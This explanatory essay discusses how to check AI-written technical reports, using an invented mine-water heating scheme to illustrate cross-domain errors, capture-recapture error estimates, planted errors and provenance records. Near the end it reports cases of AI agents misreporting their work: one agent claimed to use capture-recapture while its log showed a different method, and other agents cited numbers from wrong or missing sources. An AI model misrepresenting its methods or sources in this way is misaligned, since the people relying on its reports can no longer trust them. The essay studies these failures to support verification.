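Reputation and the risk of being sued by a client give a consulting firm a reason to check the AI-written reports it sells. But the client can't tell from this whether the firm checked them well, and an old record may be a poor guide to how a new model will perform or, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour showed, to performance on an unfamiliar task. Results on recent reports of the same kind would be more useful, provided somebody had compared those reports with what later happened.

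Signatures also remain useful if people sign for a specific check. If an engineer writes "I recalculated the heat output from the measured flow and temperature" instead of "I approve chapter 3", the reader knows what she checked and can see which claims nobody has signed for.

### Heating a town with mine water

When a mine closes and its pumps stop, the tunnels often fill with water, which the surrounding rock keeps warm. Engineers can pump this water up, extract heat from it with a heat pump, and return the cooled water underground. Suppose an AI system writes a 40-page report recommending that a town heat 1,000 homes in this way. (The town and its figures are invented.)

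The report proposes pumping 100 litres a second at 16 °C and cooling the water to 10 °C. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram and gives up 4.19 kilojoules for each degree it cools, so

heat from the water = 100 × 4.19 × 6 ≈ 2,510 kilowatts.

The heat pump delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, so three quarters of the heat comes from the water. The total output is therefore 2,510 ÷ 0.75, or about 3,350 kilowatts. The pump runs for the equivalent of 3,000 hours a year at full power and supplies about 10 million kilowatt-hours, enough for 1,000 homes that use 10,000 each.

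A computer can easily check this arithmetic. To check the rest, reviewers first list the main claims and the fields each one depends on.

| Claim | Fields | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The mine can supply 100 litres a second for 30 years | Hydrology | A hydrologist examines pumping tests |
| The water arrives at 16 °C | Hydrology | A technician measures it again |
| Each litre contains 15 milligrams of dissolved iron | Chemistry | A second laboratory tests a new sample |
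| The iron will stay dissolved | Chemistry and hydrology | A chemist and a hydrologist work together |
| The system will deliver 3,350 kilowatts | Engineering | An engineer reruns the calculation |
| The heat exchangers need cleaning once a year | Engineering and chemistry | An engineer and a chemist work together |
| The returned water will not cool the supply | Hydrology and engineering | A hydrologist and an engineer work together |
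| The scheme can repay its loan | Finance and all the others | An accountant reruns the spreadsheet with each specialist's worst plausible figure |

Four of the eight claims contain cross-domain steps. To see why they need special treatment, suppose the town sends each chapter to one specialist instead. The chemist samples water from the flooded shaft, finds almost no oxygen, and confirms that iron stays dissolved in such water. The hydrologist confirms that pumping will lower the water level by eight metres without threatening the supply. The engineer confirms that the manufacturer recommends cleaning the heat exchangers once a year if the water contains no solids.

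All three are right, but the scheme may fail. When the water level drops, air enters tunnels that were under water. Water flowing through them picks up oxygen, which turns dissolved iron into a rust-coloured solid that clogs heat exchangers. At full flow the pumps bring up about 130 kilograms of iron a day, so even a small fraction of it could clog them.

The accountant's arithmetic can be correct too. The report forecasts that £600,000 a year will be left after expenses, which include one cleaning at £20,000. The loan costs £550,000 a year. If the heat exchangers need cleaning every month, the eleven extra cleanings cost £220,000. That leaves only £380,000, so the town cannot repay the loan.

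### Finding the steps between fields

The list of claims helps if the people making it also write down the conditions each claim depends on. Next to "the iron will stay dissolved" they would write "no oxygen reaches the water", and next to the claim about supply they would write "the water level falls by eight metres". Somebody then has to ask whether either condition could affect the other. Eight claims make only 28 pairs to consider, but 200 would make 19,900, so people would need software to pick out likely conflicts.

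AI reviewers may be good at checking the steps between fields. Nguyen and colleagues tested a system that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions, assumptions and claims. It found 68 per cent of the planted errors in reasoning, compared with 37 per cent for a single prompt about the whole paper. Their test did not single out steps between fields, but a reviewer would need a running summary to connect a falling water level on page 6 with a cleaning schedule on page 27.

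Once somebody finds the conflict, it helps to turn it into a question with a measurable answer. The hydrologist, chemist and engineer could ask how much oxygen the water will contain when it reaches the heat exchanger after a month of pumping at full rate. The hydrologist knows which tunnels will drain, the chemist knows how oxygen affects the iron, and the engineer knows how much solid material the equipment can tolerate. A person who has run a similar scheme might know the answer from experience.

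The town could also pump at the full rate for a month before ordering any heat pumps, and measure the oxygen, iron and temperature. This would test several claims at once without relying on anybody's reasoning. It would not show whether the returned water will eventually cool the supply, because that cooling could take years. To check for that, the hydrologist could put dye in the returned water and time how long it takes to reach the intake.

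### Estimating how many errors remain

After fixing the errors they have found, the town's officials want to know how many are left. Software engineers have a similar problem when they decide whether to inspect a document again, and they borrowed a method from biology called *capture–recapture*. To estimate how many deer live in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second group and see what share has marks.

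Suppose two reviewers read the whole mine-water report independently. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 4 errors on both lists. The second reviewer has found 4 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, which suggests that she finds about a third of all errors. Her 10 errors would then be a third of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30.

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different errors, so about 12 remain.

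The officials can check this figure with planted errors. Before the reviewers start, somebody secretly adds 10 errors to the report. The reviewers find 6 of these as well as the 18 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 60 per cent of the real errors, and

estimated total = 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that in 1972 Mills proposed planting errors in software, and in 1973 Basin proposed comparing two testers.

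Both estimates are very rough, so their agreement on 30 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reviewers had shared 3 errors instead of 4, capture–recapture would have given 40; with 5, it would have given 24. Finding 6 of 10 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, so the real total could be from about 20 to 70.

### Why two similar reviewers make a report look safer

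More seriously, capture–recapture requires the reviewers to miss errors independently, like the two scans of the charm experiment's film. If both reviewers find the easy errors and miss the rest, their findings overlap more and the estimate of total errors falls.

Suppose the report really contains 30 errors, and the reviewers again find 12 and 10, but share 6 because they tend to notice the same things. The formula now gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. They have found 16 different errors, so the officials conclude that 4 remain when 14 do. This requires a correlation of only about 0.29 between the reviewers' successes. The studies of AI judges mostly found higher correlations, though on other tasks. If both reviewers produced the same list, the estimate of remaining errors would be zero.

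The estimate also leaves out errors that neither reviewer could have found. Suppose the report contains 8 more errors in cross-domain steps, and neither reviewer knows enough to recognise any of them. The reviewers' lists and the estimate would stay the same, but the true total would be 38.

Reviewers who divide the work cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. A chemist and an accountant would find few of the same errors, even in a fairly good report. If they found 12 and 10 errors and shared only one, the formula would give a total of 120 errors. The method requires both reviewers to look for the same kinds of errors in the same pages, so it is hard to combine with specialist refereeing.

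Briand and colleagues tested these estimates on real inspections. Software professionals at a NASA centre had searched requirements documents for between 15 and 29 known defects, with six to eight people reading each document. Briand's team compared estimates calculated from the defect lists of smaller groups of these readers with the true totals. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four readers. With three readers, the best-performing version typically underestimated the total by 27 per cent.

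Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain. They improved the estimates by grouping the faults, such as those that many readers had found and those that few had, and estimating each group separately.

For two reviewers, El Emam and Laitenberger recommend an estimator that allows for differences in ability. Its usual form adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives 13 × 11 ÷ 5 − 1 = 27.6 for our reviewers. In their simulations, using this estimate to decide whether to inspect again led to better decisions than never inspecting again. So even a poor estimate can help us decide whether to check further, although it would be a bad reason to declare a report safe.

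Engineers have had decades to adopt capture-recapture, but there is little evidence of how it performs in everyday use. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that most software studies had evaluated the estimators and that experience of applying them was still needed.

### Why planted errors can also mislead

Reviewers who use planted errors to estimate the number of real ones will get too low a figure if the planted errors are easier to find. Suppose they find 18 real errors and 60 per cent of the planted ones. They would estimate that there are 30 real errors in total, but if they found only 30 per cent of the real ones, there are 60. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by John Musa and others that planted faults are usually easier to find in software, because it is hard to plant faults that resemble natural ones.

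Whoever plants errors in a scientific paper to test reviewers can make the reviewers look good or bad by choosing how obvious the errors are. The models Litvak tested found his first set of planted errors so easily that he had to make harder ones, often by deleting information. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, and detection generally rose with severity.

If reviewers tend to catch the same errors, or planted errors are easier to find than real ones, the estimated total will be too low. Both methods could therefore give an estimate of 30 when the true total is much higher.

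Planting different kinds of errors makes the result more informative. Suppose 6 of the 10 planted errors each involve only one field, and the other 4 are in steps that connect fields (for example, somebody lowers the planned water level without changing the chemistry chapter). The reviewers find 5 of the 6 and 1 of the 4. Of the 18 real errors they find, 15 involve only one field and 3 are in steps that connect fields.

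| Kind of error | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one field | 5 of 6 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Cross-domain | 1 of 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

The total is still 30, but three quarters of the remaining errors now appear to be in the steps between fields. The officials should therefore arrange a joint session between specialists rather than pay for another chemist. The figures are only suggestive because so few errors were planted, but AI reviewers could check hundreds of altered copies cheaply.

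Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors a checker misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 60 per cent of 90 mistakes planted in papers about AI. The checker also reported mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate as planted ones, those 60 papers contain about 440 mistakes, an average of about seven per paper rather than the four confirmed.

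Anyone who plants errors also has to remove them. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of notes with a worked exercise, passes on a warning against leaving planted faults in software. LIGO's unlogged fake signal from 2007 shows that this can happen even in a careful collaboration. The town should plant errors only in copies of the report and keep a list of the errors.

### Sampling the claims that passed

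The officials can also have an expert closely examine a random sample of accepted claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports such a test on 14,274 statements about heart disease that an AI checker had accepted. A human expert reviewed 100 of them and found 5 wrong. The sample over-represented statements that a second AI judge had disputed. Adjusted for this, the estimated error rate was 3.2 per cent, or about 452 statements, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

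The disputed statements had an error rate of 27.3 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for randomly chosen ones. Disagreement between AI checkers is therefore a good guide to where an expert should look, although their agreement is only weak evidence of correctness.

Checking a random sample of claims can find the report's own mistakes rather than planted ones. But the result depends on the expert judging each claim correctly, and Huang's researchers often failed to do so unaided. The cardiology expert could compare each statement with a published guideline, but there is no guideline for how this town's mine will behave.

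### Would a permanent record of the work help?

The mine-water report would be easier to check if readers could see where every number came from. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes software that records this for a group of researchers and their AI agents. An agent publishes each dataset, analysis and argument as a separate item that nobody can alter, and corrects mistakes by publishing a new item. In each argument, the agent must state its claims and the conditions under which they hold, link each claim to specific evidence, such as one row of a table, and label anything without evidence as an assumption. It can also say what result would count against a claim.

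In a record like this, the claim that the iron stays dissolved might come with the assumption that no air reaches the water. A hydrologist who had just read about the eight-metre drop would then have a good chance of noticing the problem.

Such records should also expose numbers that do not come from where the text suggests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced the numbers in papers by AI research agents and found some that came from the wrong source. A few others had no saved source, in some cases apparently because the agent had worked out the number while writing.

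A log can also show that an agent did not use the method it named. In a case from *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI system had to estimate how many different documents a set of sources contained. It named capture–recapture as its method, but the log showed that it had scaled up from samples of about thirty documents per source. It had already downloaded the data it needed to look for duplicates but never used them.

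Pratt's software checks only the form of an argument, for example whether the agent filled in every required field and whether the links work. People or other agents must judge the reasoning. If the agent never considered that air might enter the tunnels, it would not list this as an assumption, and the record would still look complete.

The software is free and agents can do most of the writing, so the main burden is the time people spend reading the record. Pratt does not estimate that time. The paper's example record is synthetic, and Pratt leaves testing with a range of researchers for future work. Even so, the town could ask for a record of sources and assumptions with its report, because this would take little effort and make most other checks easier.

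### Would it help to share the checks?

When a researcher checks part of a paper, nobody else usually hears about it. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, call for a shared system in which people attach each check to a specific claim in a specific version of a document. They rank checks on eight levels, from a note that the document is relevant to a topic up to successful use in practice. The levels in between include checking one claim, running the code, and repeating the study with new data. With this system, readers could tell whether twenty people had skimmed a report or one person had tested it.

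Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that they do not simply follow the crowd. The system would also suggest what to check next, using a formula in which

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × gain) ÷ cost.

"Fit" is how well a person's skills suit the task, "value" is how much it matters whether the claim is true, and "gain" is how much a check of that depth would add. Suppose the town is choosing between a second laboratory test of the iron and a joint study of how pumping affects it. If the joint study is six times as uncertain, five times as neglected and four times as expensive, but the two are otherwise equal, its priority is 6 × 5 ÷ 4 = 7.5 times as high.

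The formula handles cross-domain steps poorly because it scores one contributor at a time, and no single specialist is a good fit for a step that needs two specialisms. These steps would therefore score low on fit and get lower priority, even though they most need attention. Scoring pairs of people would solve this, but somebody would first have to notice that the step exists.

A system like this would be good at showing which claims nobody had checked and at preserving small checks that would otherwise be lost. It would need a lot of expert time and an organisation to verify contributors' identities and enforce the rules. Zong and Zhang do not estimate the cost, and no one has tried the whole system. Some parts already exist. PubPeer lets readers comment publicly on published papers, PREreview and Peer Community In organise reviews of papers not yet published in a journal, and ResearchHub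 pays people for particular tasks. Zong and Zhang note that coverage can be uneven when contributors choose what to review.

They also consider the objection that such a system could make poor work look respectable. To prevent this, they would label any item that no qualified person has evaluated, and decide separately which items deserve experts' time. That seems sensible, though people may still mistake several successful low-level checks for an endorsement of the whole document.

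The system would probably suit published research better than a report for one town, which few outsiders have reason to read. But the town's officials could apply the same idea on a single sheet of paper, listing each main claim with who checked it, how thoroughly and against which version. If they had sent each chapter to one specialist, the entry for "the iron will stay dissolved" would list only the chemist's test of still water. They could then see, before borrowing any money, that nobody had tested the claim with the pumps running.
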